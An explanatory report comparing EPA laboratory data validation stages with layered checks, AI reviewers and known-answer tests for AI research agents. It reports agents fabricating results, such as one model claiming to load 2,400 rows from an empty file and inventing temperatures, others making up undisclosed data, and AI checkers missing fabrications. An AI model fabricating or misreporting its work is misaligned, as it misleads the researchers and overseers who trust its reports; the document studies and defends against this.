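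Partial checking suits laboratory data fairly well because many results share a calibration, an instrument and a formula, so recalculating one result gives some evidence about whether the others are correct. It is much less likely to catch an isolated typing mistake. If the first sample misses a mistake, the rule about widening the check doesn't help, because the reviewer has no reason to look further.

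### What EPA's software checks

In traditional validation, an experienced chemist goes through hundreds of pages by hand, which can delay decisions and raise costs, according to CLU-IN, a website about cleaning up contaminated sites. EPA has therefore automated much of the work for its contract laboratories with a system called EXES.

A laboratory submits its results in a standard electronic format and can test the file's structure before submitting. EXES then compares the data with the laboratory's contract and, separately, with the National Functional Guidelines. Staff still check by hand that the accompanying documents are complete. The laboratory receives a report of any defects within 72 hours and can send missing or corrected data. The regional office receives the validation results.

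EPA's *Electronic Data Exchange & Evaluation System (EXES)* (2018), a two-page fact sheet, reports that the system is 99.9 percent accurate and saves 80 percent of the cost of manual validation. It does not explain how EPA measured either figure. Accuracy could mean that the software applies its rules correctly, which is easier than reaching the same conclusion as an experienced chemist.

The software goes quite deep. For routine organic and inorganic data, it includes recalculation and earns the label S3VE. For dioxins and similar compounds, the New England office reported in 2020 that it reached only Stage 2A. People have to do the rest:

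- Stage 4, because someone has to look at the chromatograms
- Any check for which the guidelines call for professional judgement
- Field blanks and field duplicates, which can reveal problems with sampling
- Results above the highest calibration standard, where the instrument's response is uncertain
- Performance evaluation samples, whose correct values EPA knows and the laboratory does not

The depot's failed spike also belongs on this list. According to EPA's mid-Atlantic office, the automated qualifiers do not account for matrix spikes for organic compounds such as benzene. EXES can report that the recovery was 75 percent and the limit 76, but only a person reviewing the spike would add the J. Under an automated review alone, the result could therefore be reported as 6.6, without the J, and labeled S3VE. A manual Stage 2A review would have produced 6.6 J, so the result with the higher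 stage number would be the less informative one.

One reason to leave this decision to a person is that it requires knowledge of the site. A laboratory spikes one sample, but the result may apply to others. New England's reviewers extend the qualifier to all samples of the same kind if they are similar enough, and must explain why if they limit it to a few. At the depot, the reviewer has to decide whether the water in the other wells would suppress benzene in the same way.

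If a laboratory sends corrected data, the reviewer can have EXES produce new reports, but according to New England's manual, this deletes any edits made by hand to the old ones. A reviewer who had added the J by hand would have to remember to add it again.

### Errors that happen before the laboratory

The main criticism of validation is that it concentrates on the laboratory, while much of the uncertainty can come from the sampling location and method. A Stage 4 review can establish that a bottle contained 6.6 µg/L of benzene, but the concentration in the aquifer may differ because the technician took stagnant water from the well or because the well is in the wrong place to intercept the contamination.

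The city's plan for the scrapyard, which assumed a standard deviation of 40 mg/kg between lead results, shows how large the difference can be. If laboratory error has a standard deviation of 8 mg/kg, or about 10 percent of a typical result of 80, it accounts for only 8²/40², or 4 percent, of the variance, because independent errors combine through their squares. Differences between sampling locations account for the other 96 percent. A perfect laboratory would reduce the standard deviation only to 39.2 mg/kg, and the city would need 26 samples instead of 27.

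These numbers are invented, and the share of error from each source differs from site to site. In a well-mixed tank of water, the laboratory could easily be the larger source. In soil, where a flake of old paint can contain more lead than everything around it, location will often matter more. A project can find out by collecting field duplicates. The Vashon Island project had one duplicate for 13 soil samples, which gives only a rough idea of how much the soil varies over a short distance.

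Validation catches some sampling mistakes. If a bottle arrives with an air bubble larger than a pea, some of the benzene may have escaped from the water, and Defense Department reviewers mark a detected result J−. New England's reviewers normally reject results from sediment that is less than 10 percent solid. Blanks can also reveal contamination introduced in the field. All of these mistakes leave evidence in the bottle or the paperwork, but a badly placed well does not.

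EPA's documents assign sampling to steps other than validation. The sampling design belongs in the quality assurance project plan (QAPP). The 2009 guidance explicitly excludes sampling and points to the later usability assessment, which also draws on the field logs. The San Francisco draft also leaves it to a separate assessment to determine whether the samples represent the area and whether there are enough of them, and it repeatedly warns against relying on validation alone.

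This answers the criticism only if someone carries out the other steps and the people making the decision see the results. EPA's sample spreadsheet has columns for the qualifier and the validation stage, but none for the quality of the sampling. Someone who receives only the spreadsheet can see that the laboratory's work passed a deep review and may assume the whole measurement did. If the city's technician had taken all 27 samples from the cleanest corner of the scrapyard, every one could still carry the label S4VEM and no qualifier.

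## Layered checks on the code, logs and reports of AI research agents

EPA's stages run from quick checks to laborious ones. Some developers of AI research agents now review work in a similar order, running simple programs first and then having an AI reviewer read the code. One example is VeriLoop, a system from November 2026, whose developers were responding to two audits that had found serious problems in agents' work.

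### What a reader of the paper misses

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSCORE*, compared 144 AI-written papers with their code. The papers came from three automated research systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. A coding agent extracted each reported result and looked for contradictions in the code and logs. If reading did not settle the matter, it ran the code. It reached these verdicts on 6,978 claims:

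| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The evidence supports the claim | 50.0% |
| The agent could not verify the claim | 28.8% |
| The code runs a different experiment from the one described | 16.8% |
| The reported result differs from the logs or from a new run | 3.0% |
| The code uses different data from those described | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 21.2 percent, which Chen and colleagues call the fabrication rate. Their definition also covers programming mistakes and real numbers copied from the wrong run, but some cases are fabrication in the strict sense. For example, one evaluation script added random noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85, and the paper reported 85.5 percent as a measured result.

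The rate depends heavily on which system wrote the paper. It was 0.4 percent for FARS, the newest of the three systems, and over 50 percent for MLR-Agent, from 2025. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular agent's rate.

The figure is also probably too low. Six experts checked the fabrications that the method flagged in 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of 144 flags (98.6 percent) when the coding agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, and 270 of 337 (80 percent) when it was OpenAI's Codex. If the two agents counted claims in the same way, Claude Code found at most 53 percent of the fabrications in those papers. Chen and colleagues used Claude Code for the full study because it produced fewer false positives, and they did not measure how many fabrications it missed.

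The conference papers had also received AI reviews. Chen and colleagues found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 of those papers, and the AI reviewers had missed 86.2 percent of these claims. When a review raised a relevant concern, it was usually that the paper contradicted itself. Only 4 percent of these reviews mentioned a mismatch between the text and the code.

The second audit, *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), tested what agents do when they cannot honestly finish a task. It gave seven models 33 such tasks, for 231 runs. In one task, the file of sensor readings contained column headings but no data. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C and drew up a maintenance schedule for pumps that were not in the data.

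The study found an integrity problem in 34.2 percent of runs, but fewer than half of those were misconduct. The annotators failed 36 runs, or 15.6 percent of the total, and judged the other runs with problems to be poor work without misconduct. The study used only three tasks of each kind, and the three researchers annotated the runs themselves without measuring how well they agreed.

Part of the problem came from an instruction that forbade the agents to stop or report failure. On the tasks with missing data, agents made up data without disclosing it in 13 of 63 runs with the instruction and 2 of 63 without it. Removing the instruction mainly made them more likely to disclose synthetic data, since the number of runs in which they generated it only fell from 36 to 35.

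### From checking that files exist to tracing numbers

The simplest protection is to reject any claim without supporting files. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Ruiying Chen, 2025) describes a system that checks a task before and after it runs. Beforehand, the agent has to name the run, the measurements it will record and the files it will produce. Afterwards, a program looks up the run in a logging system and confirms that it finished and that the files exist.

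Chen tried this on eight tasks. Without either check, the agent claimed success on all eight and had evidence for none. Chen counted two false claims with only the later check and none with both. But the later check had already blocked both false claims, so adding the earlier one saved computing time by catching such problems before the run but kept no more false claims out of the final report. The count of zero also follows almost directly from the definition, because a "false claim" was one without files and the system rejects claims without files.

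A file can exist and still contain a wrong number. VeriLoop, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, describe, therefore also checks what the files contain. Its first layer consists of ordinary programs that run in milliseconds and do not use a language model:

- **A claim ledger.** The agent records each claim's wording, measure and dataset. The claim moves from "proposed" to "supported" only after meeting seven conditions. For example, the logs must match their recorded hashes, the planned repeat runs and comparison methods must be there, and the wording must not have changed since the latest evidence came in.
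- **A number tracer.** This program looks in the logs for the decimals in the report and allows for unit changes, so that 0.65 matches 65 percent. It flags numbers with three or more decimal places that are in no log, numbers with the wrong sign, and numbers missing from the specific log that the report cites.
- **A code scan.** This program reads the scripts without running them. It looks for results typed into the code, random data that replace a missing file, and models chosen by their test scores, among other patterns.

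All three checks have gaps. For four of the ledger's seven conditions, including the number of repeat runs, the program relies mostly on what the agent declares. Unlike the context-based checker from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the tracer does not compare the words around a number, so a real number from the wrong experiment can pass unless the report cites a log that does not contain it.

The second layer is an AI reviewer that can read the workspace but not change it. It receives the file paths, their hashes and a list of defects to look for, but not the agent's summary, which might bias it toward approval. VeriLoop approves the work only if it passes both layers.

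### Sixteen workspaces

Yang and colleagues tested the layers on 16 workspaces, of which nine were clean and seven defective. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had produced half of them and Codex the other half. Each AI reviewer judged every workspace three times, and the table shows the majority verdicts:

| Reviewer | Defective workspaces blocked | Clean workspaces approved |
|---|---|---|
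| First layer alone | 5 of 7 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 of 7 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku | 7 of 7 | 9 of 9 |
| Codex | 7 of 7 | 9 of 9 |
| First layer and Codex, with either able to block | 7 of 7 | 7 of 9 |

Codex made all 48 of its judgements correctly, while Haiku raised two false alarms that the majority vote removed. Adding the first layer to Codex made the result worse, because it blocked two clean workspaces and caught nothing Codex had missed. The argument for using the first layer is its very low running cost.

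One of the two false alarms concerned a confidence interval. A model had made 25 errors on 10,000 test items, so its accuracy p was 0.9975. The report gave a 95 percent interval from 0.9965 to 0.9985 and said that it came from a standard approximation:

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.9975 ± 0.0010

The calculation is right, but the tracer flagged the interval because the agent had not logged it. The other false alarm was over a minus sign. The log contained −1.4598, which was correctly written in the report as "1.4598 percentage points below".

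Yang and colleagues first labelled the workspace with the interval as defective, then changed the label after an internal audit. The change seems justified, but Codex's perfect score depends on it. Under the original label, Codex would have caught seven of eight defective workspaces.

Only four of the first layer's five catches were for the right reason. In the fifth, a workspace reported a sales total of 720.591 when the monthly values in its log added up to 720.587. The first layer blocked it only because 28 other numbers were in rescaled units that the tracer did not recognise, and still blocked it after Yang and colleagues corrected the total. In the other four catches, Yang and colleagues had planted the defect in a clean workspace. Only two of the seven defects had arisen naturally, and the first layer properly detected neither.

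Sixteen workspaces are too few to estimate rates precisely. Catching seven out of seven is compatible with a true detection rate from about 65 to 100 percent. The researchers who built VeriLoop also assigned the labels.

The test did not show that hiding the agent's summary helps. When Haiku and Sonnet received the summary as well as the files, none of their majority verdicts changed. How well the files are organised may matter more. The AI auditors tested in *DiscoveryAgent* were less accurate on claims from two agents whose records were less structured.

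### The wrong denominator

Both layers missed one of the natural defects when Claude Sonnet was the reviewer. An agent was analysing how flame speed changes with pressure. It split the measurements into segments, fitted a curve to each and reported the root-mean-square error, a measure of how far the points lie from the curve:

RMSE = √(Σe² / n)

Here e is the distance of each point from the curve, and n is the number of points in the segment. The agent's script divided by the number of points in the whole dataset instead. Suppose a segment has 25 of 100 points and its squared errors add up to 1. The correct RMSE is √(1/25), or 0.2, but the script would report √(1/100), or 0.1. The mistake made every segment's fit look better than it was, especially for the smallest segments. It also distorted the AIC, a score analysts use to choose between models.

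None of the mechanical checks could detect this mistake. The script finished without an error, the log contained the wrong value, and the report matched the log. Rerunning the script would produce the same value. Codex and Haiku detected the mistake every time, but Sonnet missed it in all six attempts, including the three in which it also had the summary.

An EPA reviewer at Stage 3 would have a good chance of catching a similar error, because the reviewer recalculates the result independently instead of rerunning the laboratory's software. An AI check that only reruns the agent's code is therefore weaker than EPA's recalculation, though both might be called "recomputing the result".

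The other error the first layer missed was a conclusion that the numbers did not fully support. The conclusion introduced no new decimals, so the layer had nothing to trace. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a similar failure in ordinary use. Claude Fable 5 gave a researcher accurate tables from the result files, then invented an account of what one of the scripts did. The researcher noticed only because the account was inconsistent with the experiment's design.

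### New tasks and other people's papers

Yang and colleagues had already seen the 16 workspaces when they finished the first layer's rules, so they also tested the layer on new material. They locked the rules and had Claude Haiku attempt 21 tasks from *SciIntegrity-Bench*. Haiku completed 18 and, according to their review, avoided the trap in all 18.

Since no report was defective, the trial could test only for false alarms and could not show how many real defects the first layer would catch. The code scan raised no false alarms. The tracer checked 289 numbers and wrongly flagged two, one in each of two reports. The first was a midpoint that the script had calculated from two logged values but not printed. The second came directly from the input data, which the tracer did not search. Six of the 18 reports contained no numbers for the tracer to check.

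They then ran the first layer on seven papers that the developers of another system, AI-Researcher, had published as showcases. It traced 152 of 184 decimals. Of the other 32, seven were harmless details such as settings. The remaining 25, from three papers, were results that the published logs did not support. One paper reported values of up to 0.1226 for a measure of how well a program recommends products, but the highest value in its 12 logs was 0.0693. Another gave two final training losses although all five of its log files were empty.

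These findings are a good reason to ask the developers for the missing logs, but they do not prove fabrication, because the numbers may have come from unpublished runs. The code scan flagged nothing in the papers' 79 scripts, but it may have missed problems, because nobody had established whether the scripts were sound.

### How often automated warnings are right

Someone has to decide what each warning means, and experience with other systems shows how much this varies. YouRA is a research agent that checks after each experiment for invented data and typed-in results. Woo, Lee and Huang (2026), in *YouRA*, also had four AI judges look for problems in finished papers by YouRA and two other systems. People then checked 270 of the judges' warnings against the evidence:

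| Type of warning | Checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The paper describes a method that the agent did not use | 102 | 90% |
| Faked results | 85 | 75% |
| Mathematical errors | 21 | 71% |
| Nonexistent or incorrect citations | 62 | 52% |
| All | 270 | 75% |

A warning about a citation was therefore not much better than a coin toss. The human evaluators also disagreed at times, and a fourth who rechecked 90 of the warnings reached the same verdict on 69. The study covers only warnings that the judges raised, so it does not show what they missed. It also does not test the check that YouRA runs after each experiment.

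A warning that looks false can still be useful. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reviews 20 warnings about scientific code that had passed its tests. In some cases the code did differ from its instructions, and in others the instructions contradicted themselves or the tests were too weak to distinguish correct code from incorrect code.

For VeriLoop, Yang and colleagues sensibly recommend blocking work at once if the code scan raises an alarm, since it raised no false alarms in their tests. They recommend passing the tracer's warnings to the AI reviewer instead. Similarly, EPA calls for a closer look at a result after a failed spike rather than automatic rejection.

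### EPA's stages and the closest AI checks

The developers of these AI systems did not design their checks around EPA's stages, so matching the two is a proposal:

| EPA stage | Closest AI check | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1: samples and results present | EviBound confirms that the run finished and the files exist; VeriLoop compares log hashes | Well |
| 2A: blanks, spikes and duplicates | VeriLoop's ledger asks for repeat runs and comparison methods | **No good equivalent** for blanks and spikes; repeat runs resemble duplicates |
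| 2B: instrument calibrated | *Scientist World* (2026) checks that a fresh copy of the workspace has all the code it needs | **No good equivalent**; nobody tests whether the model is working properly that day |
| 3: results recalculated | The coding agent in *FABSCORE* reruns code; VeriLoop traces numbers to logs | Partly, because both can repeat a wrong formula |
| 4: instrument outputs inspected | VeriLoop's AI reviewer reads the code and logs | Well in purpose, but its reliability is uncertain |

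The gaps are in the middle layers, where neither EviBound nor VeriLoop requires a control such as a blank or a spike alongside each real analysis. For an agent, a blank might be a dataset with its labels shuffled, in which a sound analysis should find nothing. A spike would be a dataset with an effect of known size added.

For Stage 2B, *Scientist World*, an environment for AI research agents, saves each job with the exact code it ran. This identifies the software, as a serial number identifies an instrument, but calibration also requires testing against a known standard.

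The order of the stages does not carry over either. EPA leaves the raw instrument outputs until last because a chemist needs a long time to read them. For an AI agent's work, a program can scan all the code in under a second, while repeating the runs may take weeks of computing. *FABSCORE* reads the code first and runs it only if necessary. It still could not verify 28.8 percent of claims, partly because some experiments took too long to repeat. If a reviewer read all the code but recomputed nothing, the label "Stage 4" would be misleading, because it implies that the reviewer also completed Stages 1 to 3.

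### Labels and qualifiers for an agent's claims

EPA's labels could still work for AI agents with two changes, though nobody seems to have tried this. First, the label would list every check completed instead of only the highest stage. It could keep EPA's letters E and M, for electronic and manual review, and add A for review by an AI. An AI reviewer needs its own letter because, unlike a fixed program, it can give a different answer when it repeats a check.

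Second, each claim would have its own label. The code that EPA puts next to each result describes the review of the whole data package, but a reviewer of an agent's report may have recalculated the headline figure and only skimmed the rest.

The qualifiers would record what the reviewer concluded. For an agent's report on the fuel depot, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Checks | Qualifier | Reason |
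|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene averaged 3.2 µg/L in 2026 | 1E, 3M, 4A | None | A chemist calculated the same average from the data |
| Benzene at one well fell by 90 percent | 1E, 3E, 4M | R | Both measurements were "not detected" |
| Benzene at another well shows no trend | 1E, 3E, 4A | U, 8% a year | The analysis could not have detected a smaller change |
| The forecast has an average error of 0.4 µg/L | 1E, 3E, 4A | J− | The agent reported the best of 20 runs, so the true error is probably larger |
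| Leaving out the oldest wells makes no difference | 1E | NT | No log shows that the agent ran this analysis |

U, J− and R keep roughly their usual meanings. The number next to the U works like a detection limit and keeps readers from taking "no trend found" as proof that there is no trend.

NT, for "not traced", is new. Unlike EPA's NV, it would mean that someone looked for the evidence and did not find it. Other systems have similar categories, such as "insufficient evidence" in *FABSCORE* and "inconclusive" in YouRA. NT should not count as a rejection, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace most of the numbers that their program failed to certify.

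A qualifier should be the last resort for errors that someone can correct. If a reviewer finds a wrong denominator in a script, the agent can fix it and rerun the script, and the corrected number needs no J qualifier. Qualifiers would mainly be for problems that remain, such as missing logs, weak data or runs that cost too much to repeat.

The qualifier letters also have to stay with the numbers. Yang, Liu and Xu found that agents often report a problem in a limitations section but leave the tables and recommendations unchanged. If the software stored each qualifier in the same record as its number and inserted them together, the J− would also appear in the summary.

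The hardest part would be deciding when a claim should get a J. EPA's reviewers can look up the limits for a benzene spike, but there are no standard limits for how much an agent's results may vary between runs, or how many warnings a report can have before someone should reject it. Until there are, each project would have to set its own limits in its plan, and the same letter could mean different things in two reports.

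## Testing analysts and checkers with known answers

A review of an agent's report shows which errors the reviewer found, but not how many the reviewer missed. A known-answer test can measure that, because the tester knows the correct result and whoever is being tested does not. Environmental regulators use such tests on laboratories, and AI researchers have begun to use them on agents that analyse data and on AI checkers that look for errors in finished work.

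### Samples with a known concentration

A performance evaluation sample contains an amount of a contaminant that the laboratory does not know. The laboratory measures it, and someone else grades the result. The blanks and spikes in an ordinary batch are a less independent test, because the laboratory usually prepares them itself and knows the expected results.

Under EPA's *Laboratory Certification Program*, laboratories that test drinking water for compliance must successfully analyse samples with known values every year. The Wadsworth Center (2024), New York State's public health laboratory, adds that EPA's rules require a pass with each method. It runs its own testing program and refers laboratories to other accredited suppliers. Private companies such as NSI Lab Solutions also make the samples. When a project in New England uses a commercial sample, EPA wants the manufacturer to provide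 the true values, along with acceptance limits that it has documented and can defend scientifically.

No laboratory will hit the true value exactly, so someone has to decide how close is close enough. Neptune and Company, an environmental consultancy, describes several ways to do this. Experts can pick the limits, which is useful for newly recognised contaminants, but the limits may then shift from one round to the next. A general model gives steadier limits because it draws on many years of trials in which different laboratories measured the same material. The best known is the Horwitz equation:

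RSD = 2^(1 − 0.5 log₁₀ C)

RSD is the expected standard deviation between laboratories, as a percentage of the true value, and C is the concentration as a fraction of the sample's mass. For soil with 100 mg/kg of lead, C is 0.0001 and the RSD is 8 percent. If the limits are two standard deviations either side of the true value, any result from 84 to 116 mg/kg passes.

At low concentrations the limits get very wide. For benzene at 10 µg/L the equation gives 32 percent, so a result of 3.6 would pass, even though it is below the fuel depot's action level of 5 and the true concentration is above it. A later version of the model caps the figure at 22 percent, which raises the lowest passing result to 5.6.

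### When the laboratory knows it is a test

In a single-blind test, the laboratory knows the sample is a test but not what it contains. In a double-blind test, the sample looks like any other. EPA's New England office provided for both in its program guidance (EPA, 1996).

A laboratory that recognises a test can give it to its best chemist, recalibrate the instrument first and run the sample three times before reporting. A pass then shows how well the laboratory can perform, which may be better than how it performs on routine samples when there is a backlog. A failure is more informative, because the laboratory failed even though it was trying to do well.

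Fraud makes the difference between a laboratory's work on test samples and its routine work larger, because a laboratory that invents results for routine samples can still analyse the test sample properly. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2006) reviewed weak points in drinking water analysis after its laboratory fraud unit saw cases increase between 2000 and 2003.

Many commercial test samples arrive as a small vial of concentrate that the laboratory has to dilute, so the chemist can easily tell them from groundwater. For a double-blind test at the depot, the consultant would need ordinary bottles of water containing, say, 10 µg/L of benzene, labeled with an invented well number and packed in the same cooler as the real samples. The concentration also has to be plausible for the site, or the chemist may guess that the sample is a test.

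### A blank and a spike for an agent

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tests a method similar to the blanks and spikes that EviBound and VeriLoop lack. The paper compares its method to negative controls from epidemiology, not to laboratory blanks.

Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex a dataset and a yes-or-no question, and had it answer on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). To make a blank, they shuffled each column separately. Each column keeps its values, but a row no longer describes one person or one school, so any relationship between the columns is gone.

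A single answer could be luck. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore repeated each analysis with five small changes that should not affect the conclusion:

- adding irrelevant columns
- replacing the column names with labels such as "feature1"
- swapping the column names around, but leaving the written descriptions alone
- opening the question with a strong belief that the answer is yes
- opening it with a strong belief that the answer is no

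Twenty runs of each gave 100 answers on the real data and 100 on the shuffled data for each of 11 datasets. The third change is harsher than the others because names that contradict the descriptions might also confuse a careful human analyst.

They then applied two checks. The Yes check passes if the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The Overlap check asks whether the agent responds differently to real data and to noise:

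OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_shuffled are smoothed curves showing how often the agent gave each answer x, and OVL is the area the two curves share. OVL is 0 if the curves don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues set the limit at 0.2.

| Yes check | Overlap check | Datasets | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 5 | The agent consistently leans towards yes, and its answers differ from those on noise |
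| Pass | Fail | 1 | The agent leans towards yes, but its answers look too much like those on noise |
| Fail | Fail | 5 | The data do not support a yes |

The six failures out of 11 are less serious than they sound, because in five of them the agent's average answer on the real data was already no. But users normally run an analysis only once, which is risky because a single run could return a yes on any of the 11 datasets.

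The remaining failure concerned student-teacher ratios in schools, where the agent's average answer was 55.8. A dataset on mortgage lending had a lower average, 53.5, but passed both checks. The two differed in how much their answers overlapped with those from the blank, the runs on shuffled data. The overlap was 0.28 for the school dataset and only 0.10 for the mortgage dataset. Without the shuffled runs, the school result would have looked slightly better supported than the mortgage result.

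When the agent did find a strong relationship in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. A limit on attempts in the analysis plan is meant to stop the second habit. Asking an agent how sure it is does not help much. A supervising agent estimated how often a repeat analysis would give a more positive answer, and on shuffled data its estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual frequency.

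For the spike, Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the real outcome with an artificial one. They fitted a linear regression to each dataset, took its predictions as the signal and added random noise with this variance:

noise variance = signal variance × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the share of the total variance that the signal explains. At p = 0.1 the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, and at p = 0.01 it has 99 times. As p rose from 0 to 0.01 and 0.1, the agent's answers became more positive in nine datasets. In the other two they became more negative, which was correct because the signal ran opposite to the direction the question asked about.

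The 1 percent spike can also serve as a stricter blank. A user who would not act on so small an effect can test whether the agent's answers on the real data differ from its answers on data with a 1 percent signal. Under this test, the mortgage dataset and one on red cards in soccer no longer passed, because the agent already answered yes at 1 percent. The 1 percent signal plays much the same role as EPA's gray region.

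GPT-5.2-Codex is well out of date, and a newer agent may be less easily misled by noise. The datasets were also public, so the model's training data may have included text about them.

Shuffling every column also produces absurd records, such as a ten-year-old with a mortgage, and an agent that notices them can recognise the blank. In the county's study of arsenic and diabetes, it would be better to shuffle only the arsenic results. Older residents would still have more diabetes, and only the relationship under study would disappear, although a map of the wells might still reveal the test.

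Blanks for agents also take a lot of computation. A laboratory runs one blank for a whole batch of samples, while this study used 100 for each dataset. Most classifications settled within five runs on the real data, but the three most ambiguous datasets, where a user most needs the check, took far more.

### Checkers of policy papers

Known answers can test a checker as well as an analyst. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of government policies, and they needed a checker because reviewing every paper by hand would have cost too much. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), they wrote a codebook of research errors called CRED and used it to build a benchmark of papers with planted errors. They have compared 80 configurations of AI checkers on this benchmark.

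Recall, the share of real errors that a checker finds, rose quickly. The first "reasoning" models, about eighteen months before the September 2026 report, found around 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest cost of finding a fifth of them fell more than 400-fold in eight months.

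The 99 percent recall applies to papers with one planted error each. Recall drops when a paper contains several errors, and many of the AI-written papers that Kim and colleagues tested had several. The benchmark also covers only the kinds of error in the codebook, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect to keep revising.

Precision, the share of a checker's findings that are real errors, needs a separate test because a checker could reach perfect recall by flagging everything. An expert judged the findings of an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when the economists chose it. The precision result therefore does not show how many false alarms come with 5.6 Sol's 99 percent recall. Users also cannot rely on the checkers' confidence scores to decide which papers a person can skip, because the scores are too poorly calibrated.

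### Auditors with and without records

A checker's recall also depends on what it can read. *DiscoveryAgent* describes a test of this with three research agents that had worked on classifying variable stars. The DiscoveryAgent system itself saves each step in a structured record, Kosmos left notebooks and transcripts, and a general coding agent left one large folder of logs, code and results.

The researchers took 50 claims from each agent's report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An AI auditor then had to find the altered claims and cite evidence against them. They repeated this with five different sets of 25 and scored the auditor by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

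F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, auditing with DiscoveryAgent's structured record to search, had an F1 of 0.965, or about two mistakes in 50 claims, counting both misses and false alarms. Its scores were lower with the records of the other two agents. When it had only DiscoveryAgent's report, its F1 fell to 0.268, well below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims without reading anything. Referees who see only the text of a paper also lack such records.

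Auditors can miss an error when the correct value is in the records but hard to find. The Kosmos report overstated the coverage of one type of measurement as 58.7 percent instead of 44.3 percent. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the dataset summary pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it. In another case, the correct figure was in a notebook's output but not in the main results table, and five of nine auditors found it.

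Half of the claims in this test were false, far more than in most reports, so the test makes precision look better than it would be on a typical report. Suppose an auditor catches 96 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 4 percent of true ones. If 25 of 50 claims are false, it makes 24 correct findings and one false alarm, so its precision is 96 percent. If only two of the 50 are false, it makes about two correct findings and two false alarms, and its precision falls to about 50 percent.

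A second experiment gave people an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. Four reviewers had the paper and code, and four others also had the saved records and an AI auditor to question:

| | Paper and code | With records and AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

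The difference is large even for such small groups. The 19 unmatched findings in the second group may include real errors in the paper that nobody planted.

In both experiments, the researchers altered the claims and left the records intact, so they tested whether an auditor could notice a report disagreeing with its records. An auditor could do well on this and still miss an error that appears in both the report and the records, such as the wrong denominator in the flame-speed analysis.

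### How many errors a checker has to catch

A perfect score on a short test doesn't show that a checker will catch nearly every error. If a checker's true recall is r and someone plants n unrelated errors, the chance that it catches them all is rⁿ. With a recall of 86 percent and 20 errors, that chance is 0.86²⁰, or about 5 percent. Catching 20 out of 20 therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the checker's recall is above 86 percent.

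To find the lower limit for any perfect score, set rⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for r:

r = 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted errors, all caught | Recall is above (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 7 | 65% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A project that requires 95 percent recall would need 59 catches out of 59 planted errors. Allowing one miss raises the number of planted errors to 93, and allowing two raises it to 124.

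The same arithmetic applies to blanks, such as shuffled datasets. An agent that finds nothing in 20 of them has shown only that its false-positive rate is below about 14 percent. It would need to find nothing in 59 to show that the rate is below the usual 5 percent.

These figures assume that the errors are independent and of the kinds the checker will meet in practice. Sixty altered decimals in one table are closer to one test than to sixty, because a checker that compares the table with the log will probably catch them all.

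### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

A tester can produce almost any recall by choosing how subtle the planted errors are. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on faulty legal citations. The models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case, but in court opinions they caught 36.5 to 60.6 percent of citations to the wrong passage of the right case. They often missed these errors because they accepted a passage on the same topic as support.

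Some kinds of error are also much easier to plant than others. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A benchmark made only of altered numbers would have missed this weakness. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the 100 errors resemble those in real papers.

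AI models can produce planted errors cheaply, but most of those errors may be unusable. When *FLAWS* (2025) extended its benchmark beyond machine learning, its filters kept only 7 percent of the errors from GPT-5 and 32 percent of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The alternative is to collect natural errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* used 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of them, and only 6.1 percent of the errors it reported matched a known one. o3 is a 2025 model, and CRED's recall for models of about that time was not much higher, at around 30 percent. The two benchmarks cover different fields, so we can't tell from this comparison whether natural errors are harder to find. It would help to know how Codex 5.6 Sol does on the same 91 errors.

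Natural errors also have a drawback, because nobody knows how many there are. *To Err Is Human* (2025) shows how planted errors can help estimate the number. Its AI checker flagged 316 possible errors in 60 published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83 percent. To estimate recall, the researchers planted 90 errors, and the checker found 60 percent of them. The 60 papers would contain about 438 natural errors (263 / 0.6) if the checker also finds 60 percent of those, but about 877 if it finds only 30 percent.

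Dividing by recall is like dividing the depot's benzene result by its spike recovery, which is valid only if the spike behaves like the contaminant already in the sample. It may not, because a solvent can extract freshly added contamination from soil more easily than contamination bound to it for decades. Spike recovery can therefore overstate how much of the old contamination the method measures. Planted errors may likewise be easier to find than natural ones. VeriLoop's first layer of programs did better on planted defects than on natural ones, but that test had only seven defects.

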